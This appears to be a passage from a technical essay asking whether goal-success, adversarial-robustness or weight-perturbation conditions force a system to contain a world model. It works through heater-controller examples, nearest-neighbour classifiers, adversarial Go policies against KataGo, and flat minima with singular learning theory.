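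The remedy is to let the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the bet to a lottery at 0.55 but not to one at 0.65 reveals that it estimates the bet's chance of winning at between 0.55 and 0.65. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05, and an average regret of 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15. The method works for bets about the next observation. Richens and colleagues conclude from their one-step result that world models become necessary only for goals with several steps. That conclusion now looks too strong, because a lottery gives one-step goals the known chance for comparison that they otherwise lack, without adding steps.

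Nayebi concludes more broadly that a set of tasks forces an agent to have only the structure that the tasks test. If the right bet is nearly always "yes", an agent that always says yes has low regret and needs no memory, so the theorems about partial observation assume a fair share of confident cases for both "yes" and "no". If the tasks come from several hidden regimes, the agent must remember the regime wherever a change of regime reverses the best bet. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to building blocks of emotion, but the proof shows only that the memory states must differ.

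A single goal, the opposite extreme from all goals up to some depth, forces the policy to reflect the environment, but only very coarsely. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that an optimal policy for one non-constant reward carries n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, which is also the space needed to write the policy down. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits can't fix even the first binary digit of each.

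Most practical task sets lie between these extremes and may require only a partial model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies such models. It restricts them by affordances, roughly the actions a situation makes possible, because language models are limited as models of the whole world.

### Changing the target instead of the plant

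Success at many goals does well on the five requirements for a replacement of structural stability. The goals vary outside the agent, and one fixed policy serves them all. Richness needs the most care, because even a million one-step goals fail to provide it, while two well-chosen either-or goals provide much of it. The environment's transition probabilities stay fixed, and they are what the observer recovers. Shifts separate what varies from what is recovered less cleanly, because they change every mechanism at some point. The agent's success doesn't have to be perfect, and the bounds relate the size of its failure to the accuracy of the recovered model.

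However, the heater example shows that this condition differs in kind from the one in the control theorem. Giving an agent a new goal corresponds to changing the target r, which is the exosystem's output, without changing the plant. With the gain fixed at 2, the preset rule u = r/2 reaches every target exactly. An observer can work out the gain from the rule's power settings for several targets. The rule therefore contains a recoverable model of the heater, but it has no integrator or other internal state.

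The agents of Richens and colleagues receive the goal as an input, just as the preset rule receives r, and nothing hidden changes between one goal and the next. By the easier of Wonham's two assertions, a controller that sees only the error must store a state when its targets vary, but an agent with written instructions sees more than the error.

The structural stability theorem shows that a system must contain a copy of the process that generates the target. The many-goals theorem instead shows that it must contain a description of how the world responds to actions, which mostly describes the plant. When people talk about an AI system's world model, they usually mean something closer to this description than to an integrator. For many goals to force the system to store a state as well, the tasks must have hidden variation, such as heaters with unknown gains or Nayebi's hidden regimes.

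### Two variables that change together

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with shifts requires strictly more knowledge than reaching many goals. Their argument uses a state with two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y within the same time step.

The band and the crowd from the town square can serve as X and Y. On 48 per cent of days there are both a band and a crowd, on 12 per cent only a band, on 12 per cent only a crowd, and on 28 per cent neither. Suppose an agent's actions don't affect these figures. The chance of reaching any goal about bands and crowds then depends only on the four percentages, so an agent that knows them can plan perfectly for every such goal.

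As with the trader's records, the percentages would be the same whichever of the two attracted the other. An agent can therefore have no regret on any goal without knowing the direction of the effect, but it needs to know the direction if it has to cope with someone ordering the band to play.

The gap depends on which actions the agent can take. If it can hire the band, the transition probabilities for that action already include the band's effect on the crowd, and goals that involve hiring the band can reveal that effect. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities contain some causal information, but leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their agents must have.

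The claim "strictly more" is also justified only where both theorems apply. The 2024 theorem on shifts excludes decisions that change the environment, and the extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan assumes that the observer already knows the direct effects of the agent's actions. Many goals reveal those effects, while shifts are better at revealing how the parts of the world affect each other. Neither theorem yet covers an agent that has to learn both from scratch.

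Some questions remain open even when we know the whole transition table. Nayebi gives an example that we can picture as a lamp with two switches, where either switch lights the lamp half the time. In one world, the state of the fuse alone decides whether the lamp lights, so both switches would have had the same result. In the other, exactly one of the switches would work each time. The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds, so goals about what happens next can't show what the other switch would have done.

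### Does ordinary multi-task training qualify?

The theorem needs many goals in *one* environment. Developers often train one network on thousands of tasks, but this doesn't meet the condition if each task has its own environment. A network that learns a thousand video games, with one goal in each, faces a thousand different sets of transition probabilities. We then learn about as much from each game as we would from a single goal, unless the games share their rules of motion.

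Many tasks in one environment can still be too similar. Suppose a maintenance robot can reach an engineer with probability 0.7 but always tries to repair the machine itself. If the robot is optimal, its repairs work at least 70 per cent of the time. A hundred thousand work orders with the same choice add no further information about that success rate. To narrow the range, the robot would have to face other alternatives, such as an engineer who answers 80 per cent of the time, so that its best choice changes somewhere near the true rate. Ordinary training sets include such close choices only by accident, if at all.

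Most real tasks also let the agent experiment. A coding agent that doesn't know whether a command works on a particular machine can run it and read the error message. It may have low regret because it learns quickly, even if it knew nothing about the machine at the start. The door goals exclude this because the agent has to commit on its first move. An agent that succeeds by experimenting must remember what it has learned for as long as the task requires, so Nayebi's result on memory is more relevant here than the recovery of a fixed table.

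Finally, the failure rate δ is measured against the best possible score, which nobody knows for realistic tasks. Suppose an agent fixes 40 per cent of the bugs of some type. If the best possible policy would fix 45 per cent, δ is about 0.11. If it would fix them all, δ is 0.6, which for an agent that chooses partly at random exceeds the limit of 1/2 in Cifuentes's theorem for random policies.

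## Adversarial inputs as the replacement

A perturbation family can also consist of anything someone might do to make the system fail. Machine-learning researchers call success under such attempts adversarial robustness, but they use the term for two quite different requirements. An image classifier usually has to correctly label every picture within a small distance of a given picture. A controller or game-playing program has to succeed while an opponent interferes with the system under control or plays the other side. A classifier can meet its requirement without containing a model, but an opponent can force a controller to contain one, only if the opponent's choices are limited in the right way.

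### Small changes to a picture

A change too small for people to notice can make an ordinary network mislabel a picture. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by looking for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f_θ the network and L the penalty for a wrong answer. The change δ has size ‖δ‖, which for pictures is usually the largest change to any single pixel. The inner step finds the most damaging change of size at most ε, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage.

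Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier robust at a picture if it gives the same answer for everything within distance ε, and astute if that answer is also correct throughout that distance. If cats are one of ten equally common classes, a program that answers "cat" to every picture is robust at every picture but astute at only one in ten.

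Requiring correct answers still doesn't force a system to contain a model if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that pictures with different labels always differ by at least 2r. A program stores the training pictures with their labels and gives any other picture the label of the nearest stored one. A stored cat picture changed by less than r is less than r from the original and more than r from every stored dog picture, so the program still answers "cat". The program is therefore correct on every stored picture and on every picture less than r from one.

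Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four standard data sets, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1:

| Data set | Usual attack size ε in 2020 | Smallest distance between training pictures with different labels | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
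| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The nearest-neighbour rule needs a distance of more than 2ε, and all four data sets meet this condition. The SVHN figure for training pictures excludes three of the 73,257, which were duplicates or very noisy. The Restricted ImageNet figure excludes a similar handful.

The rule is less robust on new pictures than on stored ones. If the nearest stored picture of the same class is at distance d, the rule withstands only changes smaller than r − d/2. For CIFAR-10, with a separation of 0.220 and attacks of size 0.031, every test picture would need a stored picture of its own class within 0.158. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already named both conditions, that oppositely labelled points lie far apart and that test points lie close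 to training data. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that well-separated data can still contain pictures that are closer to another class than to their own, and the rule misclassifies these even without an attack.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues avoids this problem by using the distance to every possible picture of each class, which no finite collection provides. This idealisation does no harm to their aim of showing that accuracy and robustness are compatible. But the nearest-neighbour rule lacks ordinary accuracy on new photographs. Comparing inputs with stored examples already copes with small changes, so adding such changes to the test does little to require more than storage.

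Neural networks can store examples in this way too. According to *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025), a network whose width grows only with the logarithm of N can memorise N separated examples robustly, at a radius that doesn't shrink as N increases. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) bounds the total number of parameters needed, for every radius up to half the smallest distance between examples with different labels. Limiting the size of the network may still rule out memorisation, but then it is the size limit that prevents it, rather than the robustness condition.

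Small changes to pictures meet the requirements that the variation lie outside the supposed model and that one fixed system handle all of it, but they don't meet the richness requirement. The correct answer for every picture within ε of a picture of a cat is "cat", so even an infinite family of changes adds no new required answer. In the heater example, by contrast, every change in the gain g changed the power the controller had to supply. The family of picture changes also contains no process whose state varies while its law stays fixed, so there is nothing for an internal state to copy.

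The standard of success is strict, because one misleading change counts as a failure, and trained networks are far from meeting it. Swin-L labels 79.7 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 62.3 per cent under attacks of size 4/255 (about 0.016). It was the best of four robust ImageNet classifiers tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

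### Features closer to those people use

Adversarial training nevertheless changes what networks learn. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that ordinary classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. That same year, Engstrom and colleagues found that one can roughly reconstruct a picture from an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) cites other work from 2019 in which robust networks transferred better to new tasks and researchers used their features directly to generate images and fill in missing parts.

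Reznik and colleagues list more recent evidence for the same view. Pictures that researchers optimise to control a robust network's output also affect what people see and neural responses in monkeys' visual cortex. A 2026 experiment found stronger effects of this kind with pictures optimised for robust networks than for ordinary ones. In earlier work on small images, when a robust and an ordinary network gave different outputs for a specially generated picture, people's judgments tended to match the robust network's output.

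Other results are less favourable. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque visual areas V4 and IT, and found that they resembled the recordings no more closely than ordinary networks did. The robust networks did resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.69, despite their different architectures. Robustness training therefore seems to push networks towards a common solution, which a selection theorem might explain, but that solution differs from the macaque's. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found, in a large comparison of vision models, that the relation between robustness and similarity to people depends on the kind of similarity.

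Reznik and colleagues ran a harder test of how closely robust classifiers resemble people. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labelling an image a lion and the other a race car, for example, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to generate the images matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

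The scores near 50 per cent are not as bad as they sound, because the four scores must average 50 per cent. On each image, a person who sides with one classifier disagrees with the other. One classifier could still have scored far above the rest, but none did. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored about 86 per cent. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in generating the images, give a fairer measure of the remaining gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Among these 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree with participants more often.

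The experiment shows that adversarial training isn't sufficient, but we can't tell from it whether the training helped, because it included no ordinary classifiers. Reznik and colleagues explain that robustness constrains a classifier's boundaries only near natural pictures.

The evidence for human-like features therefore concerns what present training methods tend to find. A theorem would need the stronger claim that every classifier meeting the condition has such features, and the nearest-neighbour rule is a counterexample on any set of stored pictures. Even if the claim were true, features for recognising objects aren't a model of how those objects move or respond.

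### Weakening a disturbance without copying it

Control theorists have long studied success under arbitrary interference. In H∞ control, the designer limits the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that a ratio is useful when the disturbance comes from an opponent, because an opponent that aims only to raise the cost can do so without limit by making the disturbance larger.

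The heater shows how this criterion treats internal models. Let w be a draught, let the target be zero, and let the gain g be 2:

x' = −x + 2u + w, with e = −x.

With a correction of u = 10e, this becomes x' = −21x + w. An oscillating draught then makes the temperature swing by at most 1/21 of the draught's size, at any frequency. The integrator u' = e completely cancels the effect of a constant draught, but a draught oscillating at frequency √2 makes the temperature swing by the draught's full size.

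| Controller | Largest response to a draught of size 1, over all frequencies | Lasting error from a constant draught of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Integrator, u' = e | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional, u = 10e | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Proportional plus integrator | 0.048 | 0 |

The integrator scores no better than leaving the heater off on the worst-case measure, and adding an integrator to the proportional controller doesn't change the score. The measure can't distinguish controllers that contain a model of constant signals from those that don't.

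This is reasonable for a disturbance that can take any form. Its past values don't determine the next one, so a controller has no dynamics to copy and can at best reduce the effect of every disturbance, which control theorists call attenuation. An internal model instead handles signals that persist and follow a known law, such as a constant draught.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning applies the worst-case idea to trained policies by training one network to control the system and another to disturb it. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) describes the link to H∞ control, which under certain assumptions is equivalent to a game between a controller that minimises a cost function and an adversary that maximises it.

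In the linear version of this game with quadratic costs, neither side needs memory. *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the equilibrium as u = −Kx for the controller and h = −Lx for the disturbance, where K and L are fixed matrices and x is the current state. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) uses a controller of the same form against an adversary with a limited budget. Both papers assume that the controller measures the whole state. A controller with partial measurements may need memory to estimate the rest, with or without an opponent.

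Training against an opponent may also fail to produce a successful policy. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (2024) reports that such training is not guaranteed to be stable or to converge, even in linear problems with quadratic costs.

Arbitrary disturbances meet the five requirements better than small changes to pictures do, because different disturbances call for different inputs. They still fail the requirement that something stay the same for the system to model, because they follow no common law. Attenuation is also too lenient a standard, because it accepts any error small enough relative to the disturbance.

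### An opponent that chooses the dynamics

An opponent's choice can be much narrower. Suppose the opponent may only set the heater's gain, once, between 1.8 and 2.2, and the controller must bring the error to zero without being told the gain. The largest final error the opponent can cause is zero exactly when the final error is zero for *every* gain in the range. The controller therefore beats this opponent exactly when it succeeds across the perturbation family of the control theorem, so the argument for a stored state applies unchanged.

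As in the control theorem, the designer must fix the controller before the opponent chooses. If the opponent may change the gain at any time, no controller that learns about the gain only through the error can keep the error at zero. For example, a heater with a gain of 1.8, at rest at a target of 10, receives a power of about 5.56. If the gain then jumps to 2.2, the temperature starts rising at about 2.2 degrees per unit of time before any controller can react. A memoryless controller with high gain can keep the resulting errors small, but this only attenuates them.

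The same reasoning connects opponents to distribution shift. If the opponent picks one of Richens and Everitt's local interventions, or a mixture of them, then low regret against the pick that is worst for the system is the same as low regret under every shift in that family. Their theorem then applies, provided its other assumptions hold.

However, robust adversarial training usually has the opponent maximise cost, while the theorem concerns regret. The difference matters in the town square example. An opponent who wants the trader to earn as little as possible closes the square every day, and the trader's best reply is to stay at home. Always staying at home guarantees a payoff of zero, and no policy can guarantee more, so a trader can be optimal by this standard while knowing nothing about bands or crowds. An opponent who maximises regret would instead order the band to play every day,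 so that a trader who stays at home misses out on 0.6 a day. In the heater example, the two standards agree because the best possible error is zero at every gain.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an opponent that chooses whole training environments together with the other players in them. There too, the opponent would choose differently depending on whether its objective was regret or cost.

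### Strong Go programs

Go is a good test of whether trained systems can succeed against every opponent, because the rules are simple and fixed, the opponent can make only legal moves, and the best programs have played far above human level for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported training an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97 per cent of games. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo wrongly evaluates certain groups of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers learned to beat several superhuman programs in the same way without a computer's help.

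*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added ring-shaped positions to the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put another version through nine rounds in which an opponent learned to attack and the program learned to defend. For the third, they trained a new program built on a transformer, a different network architecture, in case the weakness came from the old one. They then froze each program and trained a new opponent against it. *Beyond the Board*, by FAR.AI, the institute behind much of this work, gives an additional figure.

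| Defended program | Positions it searched per move | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All the opponents in the table again exploited ring-shaped groups, in variations that people find no harder to handle than the original. The defences had some effect. KataGo's December 2023 network never lost to the original opponent, and the program trained in rounds beat almost every opponent it had met. A new opponent trained with less than 5 per cent of that program's computing power won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes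 little effort compared with finding it, and that covering a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

The newest defended network in these tests dates from May 2024. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has since released much stronger transformer networks. Their greater strength doesn't show whether the weakness remains, and the earlier transformer program had it too. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by exploiting this kind of flaw, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. The news site 凤凰网 reported this claim, which is not a match result, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

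A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times, in *Humans strike back* (2026), describes calm territorial play in the deciding game, so that game is not evidence for or against the old weakness.

Go meets most of the requirements well. The opponent is outside the program, different opponents call for different moves, and the rules stay the same. The difficulty is finding a single program that succeeds against every opponent. Each updated network handled the opponents it had trained against and then lost to a new one, so a theorem about programs that withstand every opponent would not have applied to any network tested.

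KataGo's failures also occur despite a perfect model of what each move does to the board, since its search applies the exact rules. Tseng and colleagues think it lacks a feature for ring-shaped groups, which amateurs learn easily. A system can therefore have an exact model of the transitions and still make serious errors in judging the resulting positions.

A player can also withstand every opponent without having a model of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against anyone, without observing or remembering the opponent's moves. But suppose the player must do nearly as well as possible against *each* opponent. Against one who always plays rock, choosing at random gives up a full point per round, because paper would win every time. To meet this stricter requirement, the player has to find out which opponent it is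 facing and remember it.

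## Perturbations of the network's own weights

Control theorists speak of perturbing a system's parameters, and the only parameters of a trained network that anyone can list are its weights. The most literal analogue of structural stability would therefore require a network to keep succeeding after small changes to its weights. Unlike new goals, shifted environments and opponents, these changes are made to the network itself.

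In the control theorem, the changes are mainly to the plant. Some early statements of the theorem, from 1974, also allow small variations in the controller, but describe its copy of the outside signals' dynamics as invariant. Whether the literal reading can work depends on which controller parameters may vary.

### Which parts of a controller may change

*Filtering, Regulation and an Internal Model Principle for Linear Delay Systems* (Medrano-Cerda, 1982) lists these parameters for ordinary linear systems before extending the principle to systems with time delays. The controller may measure signals other than the error. Its state has two parts, one for the copy of the exosystem's dynamics and one for the rest of the controller. The dynamics of the second part may change, as may the strength with which the error enters the copy and the strength with which the copy drives the plant, as long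 as the loop stays stable and the dynamics of the copy stay fixed.

We can see the difference by writing the heater's integrator with four weights:

z' = −az + be + cr, with u = fz.

The ordinary integrator has b = f = 1 and a = c = 0. In this example, it controls the heater x' = −x + 2u with a target of 10. If b or f rises to 1.1, the final error is still zero, because the loop comes to rest only when e = 0. If a = 0.01, the integrator leaks, so the loop comes to rest when e = 0.01z, and the error settles at 10/201, or about 0.05.

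The leak makes the copy inexact, because a constant target obeys r' = 0 while the leaky state, without input, obeys z' = −0.01z. The weight c must also be exactly zero, although it isn't part of the copy's dynamics. At c = 0.01, the loop settles at e = −0.1. Medrano-Cerda describes the copy as the only part of the controller that must stay fixed, but his list of permitted changes also omits the connections that would carry other measurements into it. Wonham mentions the same requirement when he says that error feedback involves "precise differencing" of the output and the reference. A network that receives r and x separately has to do this subtraction with its own weights. If it computes 1.01r − x, it makes the same error as the controller with c = 0.01.

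Medrano-Cerda's outline of the proof varies a few parameters at a time and shows what each variation makes necessary. Once the controller can compute the error from its measurements, changes in how the outside signals enter the plant are enough to make the copy necessary. For example, suppose the display that shows the target also warms the room slightly, in proportion to the target. The heater then obeys x' = −x + 2u + 0.05r. The preset power of 5 takes the room to 10.5, while the integrator lowers the power to 4.75 and reaches the target of 10.

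Perturbing the controller's input weights as well as the plant shows that the controller must measure enough to compute the error, and that only the error may drive the internal model. Perturbing these weights therefore helps to prove that feedback is necessary, but it isn't what makes the internal model necessary.

### Approximate success

If the perturbation family includes leaks, the standard of success has to be weaker. One option is what Bin and colleagues call *approximate regulation*, where the error eventually stays below some bound that may depend on where the system starts. The leaky integrator meets this standard, and the designer can reduce its error by raising b. At b = 10, a leak of 0.01 leaves an error of 0.005.

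Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012) report a similar result for a copy that is incomplete rather than leaky. If their controller's designer assumes too few outside frequencies, the error stays bounded but doesn't vanish, and adjusting one parameter can make it as small as desired.

However, a memoryless controller with high gain does equally well. At rest, the integrator with a leak of 0.01 has z = 100e, so it supplies the same power as the memoryless controller u = 100e. Both leave an error of 10/201. The memoryless controller is also much less sensitive to small changes in its own weight:

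| Controller | Weight raised by 0.01 | Final error before | Final error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset, u = 0.5r | Weight on the target | 0 | −0.2 |
| Integrator | Weight on the error, b | 0 | 0 |
| Integrator | Leak, a | 0 | 0.05 |
| Integrator | Weight on the raw target, c | 0 | −0.1 |
| Proportional, u = 100e | Weight on the error | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The memoryless controller does best at keeping its error nearly constant, but none of the three has zero error under every change in the table.

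A system can succeed exactly if it only has to store one of a few separate values. For example, a unit might replace its stored value s with tanh(2s) at each step, where tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1. This unit has two stable values, about 0.958 and −0.958. Changing the weight from 2 to 2.02 shifts them to about ±0.959, so the unit can still store a yes or a no. Several such units could store which of the ring's twelve squares the target is on and follow it without error, despite small changes in their weights.

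So for a network that chooses words or buttons, we can reasonably require exact success even when its weights change. But a network that always presses the same button can be equally robust, even though it remembers nothing.

### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Machine-learning researchers study robustness to weight changes by examining the shape of the loss, the score that training is meant to lower. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. It is flat if small changes barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Near an ordinary minimum, changing the weights by a distance ρ in the worst direction raises the loss by about ½hρ², where h is the curvature in that direction. For ρ = 0.1, the rise is about 0.005 if h = 1 and 0.5 if h = 100.

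Sharpness-aware training looks for flat minima by solving

min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) ].

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the adversary changes the weights w instead of the input image. In practice, the algorithm moves the weights a short step towards higher loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

One reason to prefer flat minima is that they take less information to describe. If a weight can be wrong by 0.1 without harm, one decimal place is enough to record it. But flatness depends on how the network divides its computation among its weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this using networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

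In the network w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same output for every input. Adding 0.01 to w₂ raises the output by 1 per cent in the first case and by 100 per cent in the second. For a squared error measured at x = 1, the largest curvature is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 for the first pair and about 20,000 for the second. Rescaling can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network does. Sharpness alone therefore can't prove that a network lacks a model, since somebody could rescale any ReLU network that contains one until it was extremely fragile.

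One reasonable reply is to judge each function by the flattest network that computes it, which here has weights (1, 1). Sharpness-aware training pushes towards flatter networks. Another reasonable reply is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight, so that raising the second weight by 1 per cent raises the output by 1 per cent in both networks.

When weights are changed by a percentage of their size, two controllers that do the same job can differ in robustness because of how they are written down. In an integrator that receives the error directly, the leak a and the weight c are both zero, and a percentage change leaves them at zero, so the integrator passes the test perfectly. But a network that updates in steps usually keeps a stored value by multiplying it by 1 at each step, and lowering that weight by 1 per cent introduces a leak.

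### A measure that survives rescaling

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its *local learning coefficient*, λ, describes how quickly the region of good weights around a minimum shrinks as the standard rises. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

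V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

With one weight and loss w², the good weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. At an ordinary minimum with d weights that all matter, λ = d/2. λ is lower if some combinations of weights can change with little or no effect on the loss.

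In the ReLU example, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). Near each point, the good weights form a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the strip's width shrinks like √ε. Rescaling changes the strip's width, and therefore the constant in the formula, but not the exponent.

This makes λ a better measure of a solution's complexity than sharpness, but a poor measure of robustness. The network with weights (100, 0.01) has the same λ as the equivalent network with weights (1, 1), yet adding 0.01 to its second weight still doubles its output. λ avoids the rescaling objection, but it doesn't define a perturbation family because it doesn't require the network to succeed under any particular set of changes.

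### From broad optima to models

Even so, breadth might indirectly favour models of the environment. The argument is that training tends to end in broad regions of good weights, that these regions contain simple solutions, and that for a rich enough set of tasks the simplest solution is such a model. *Selection Theorems* explicitly allows for a theorem about "broad" optima, or most optima, instead of all of them. Such a theorem would still be useful, because it would describe what training usually produces.

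The link from simple solutions to large regions is the easiest to defend. Suppose one solution needs ten weights to be correct to within a hundredth of their range, another needs twenty, and the remaining weights don't matter. If we draw all the weights at random, the first solution is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as the second. But this calculation favours solutions with few exact requirements, and a model may have more such requirements than its competitors.

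Suppose the heater's controller receives the error and must keep the final error below 0.06 at every gain from 1.8 to 2.2. The memoryless controller u = ke succeeds at every k above about 92. An integrator with its other weights at 1 succeeds only if its leak is within about 0.011 of zero. Breadth therefore favours the memoryless controller unless something else rules it out, such as a limit on k or a task that requires memory, like pressing the right button after the lights have gone out.

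The evidence that flat minima lead to better performance on new data is mixed. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) tested several measures of sharpness, including relative ones, on image and language networks. Sharpness correlated poorly with performance on new data, and more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution than the training data, which is where a model of the environment should help most. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) proved that even in convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys, a flat minimum can do badly on new data while a sharp one does as well as possible.

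The last step of the argument, from simplicity to a model, depends on the number of goals. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, listing the best action in each state takes about 46 bits per goal, while the table of 1,900 transition probabilities takes 15,200 bits at 8 bits each. If the action lists have no common pattern, the table is shorter than all the lists combined once there are more than about 330 goals. The agent would also need a planning program, so the actual number would be somewhat higher.

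This is a good reason to expect models on rich tasks, but a short description isn't necessarily easy for a network to use. Planning with a table takes many steps of calculation, and a network of fixed depth has a limited number of layers to do them in. A set of rough rules might be longer than the table and still suit the network better. The action lists could also share patterns that make them much shorter without revealing the transition probabilities. A theorem would have to show that the model beats every such shortcut, but the calculation compares it only with a plain list.

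Simplicity also has to compete with accuracy. Singular learning theory makes this precise for Bayesian learning, in which one starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on the data. With n examples, the favoured region is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss per example. Suppose one solution has a λ that is lower by 10. With 10,000 examples, it wins unless the other solution's loss is lower by more than 0.0092 per example. With a million examples, a difference of 0.00014 is enough to beat it. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian learning, so the formula is at best a rough guide to what a trained network will do.

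Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) report this kind of competition in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict an output from examples produced by a hidden linear rule, which was drawn from a fixed pool. A network could learn either the pool or a general method for estimating any linear rule. When the pool was of intermediate size, the networks first behaved as if they used the general method and later specialised in the pool. Carroll and colleagues attribute the switch to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, and their measurements of the local learning coefficient support this explanation.

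The result is awkward for the simplicity argument, because the simpler solution didn't last. It is also unclear which solution should count as the model, since the general method works better on new rules but the specialised one describes the source of the training rules more accurately. A researcher who wants the general method can get it more directly by using a larger pool than by searching for flatter minima.

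Networks that behave identically can also respond very differently to changes in their weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search guided by people and others by conventional training. Changing one weight in the evolved network that draws a skull could open or close the mouth, while such changes in the conventionally trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that had no clear meaning.

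When a weight changes in a better-organised network, the output changes in an orderly way rather than staying the same. Altering a model that the network uses should also change the output in an orderly way. If no change inside a network ever affected its behaviour, the network would contain no model that it uses.

### Spare parts

Redundancy is a simpler way for a network to survive damage. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. Pruning removes weights after training, often with little loss of performance. If a network still performs well under either, it didn't need some of its parts for that test, but the result doesn't show what the remaining parts represent.

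For example, ten units can each supply a tenth of the heater's preset power, r/2. If one fails and the other nine scale up their output to compensate, the total stays the same. This controller tolerates the loss of any unit, but it still misses the target by one degree when the gain rises to 2.2. Ten units that together store an integrator's value would tolerate the same loss and would also reach the target at the new gain. Switching off units therefore can't be used to distinguish the two controllers.

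Control theorists also describe the internal model as reduplicated, but its copies aren't backups. In the two-room example, neither integrator can replace the other if the heaters' gains differ, because the two settle at different powers.

### Where the condition fails

Weight changes fail the first of the five requirements for a replacement of structural stability, because they can alter the supposed model itself. They also fail the second, that a single system stay fixed across the whole family, because every change of weights produces a different system. There is no reason to expect the changed networks to all succeed by the same means.

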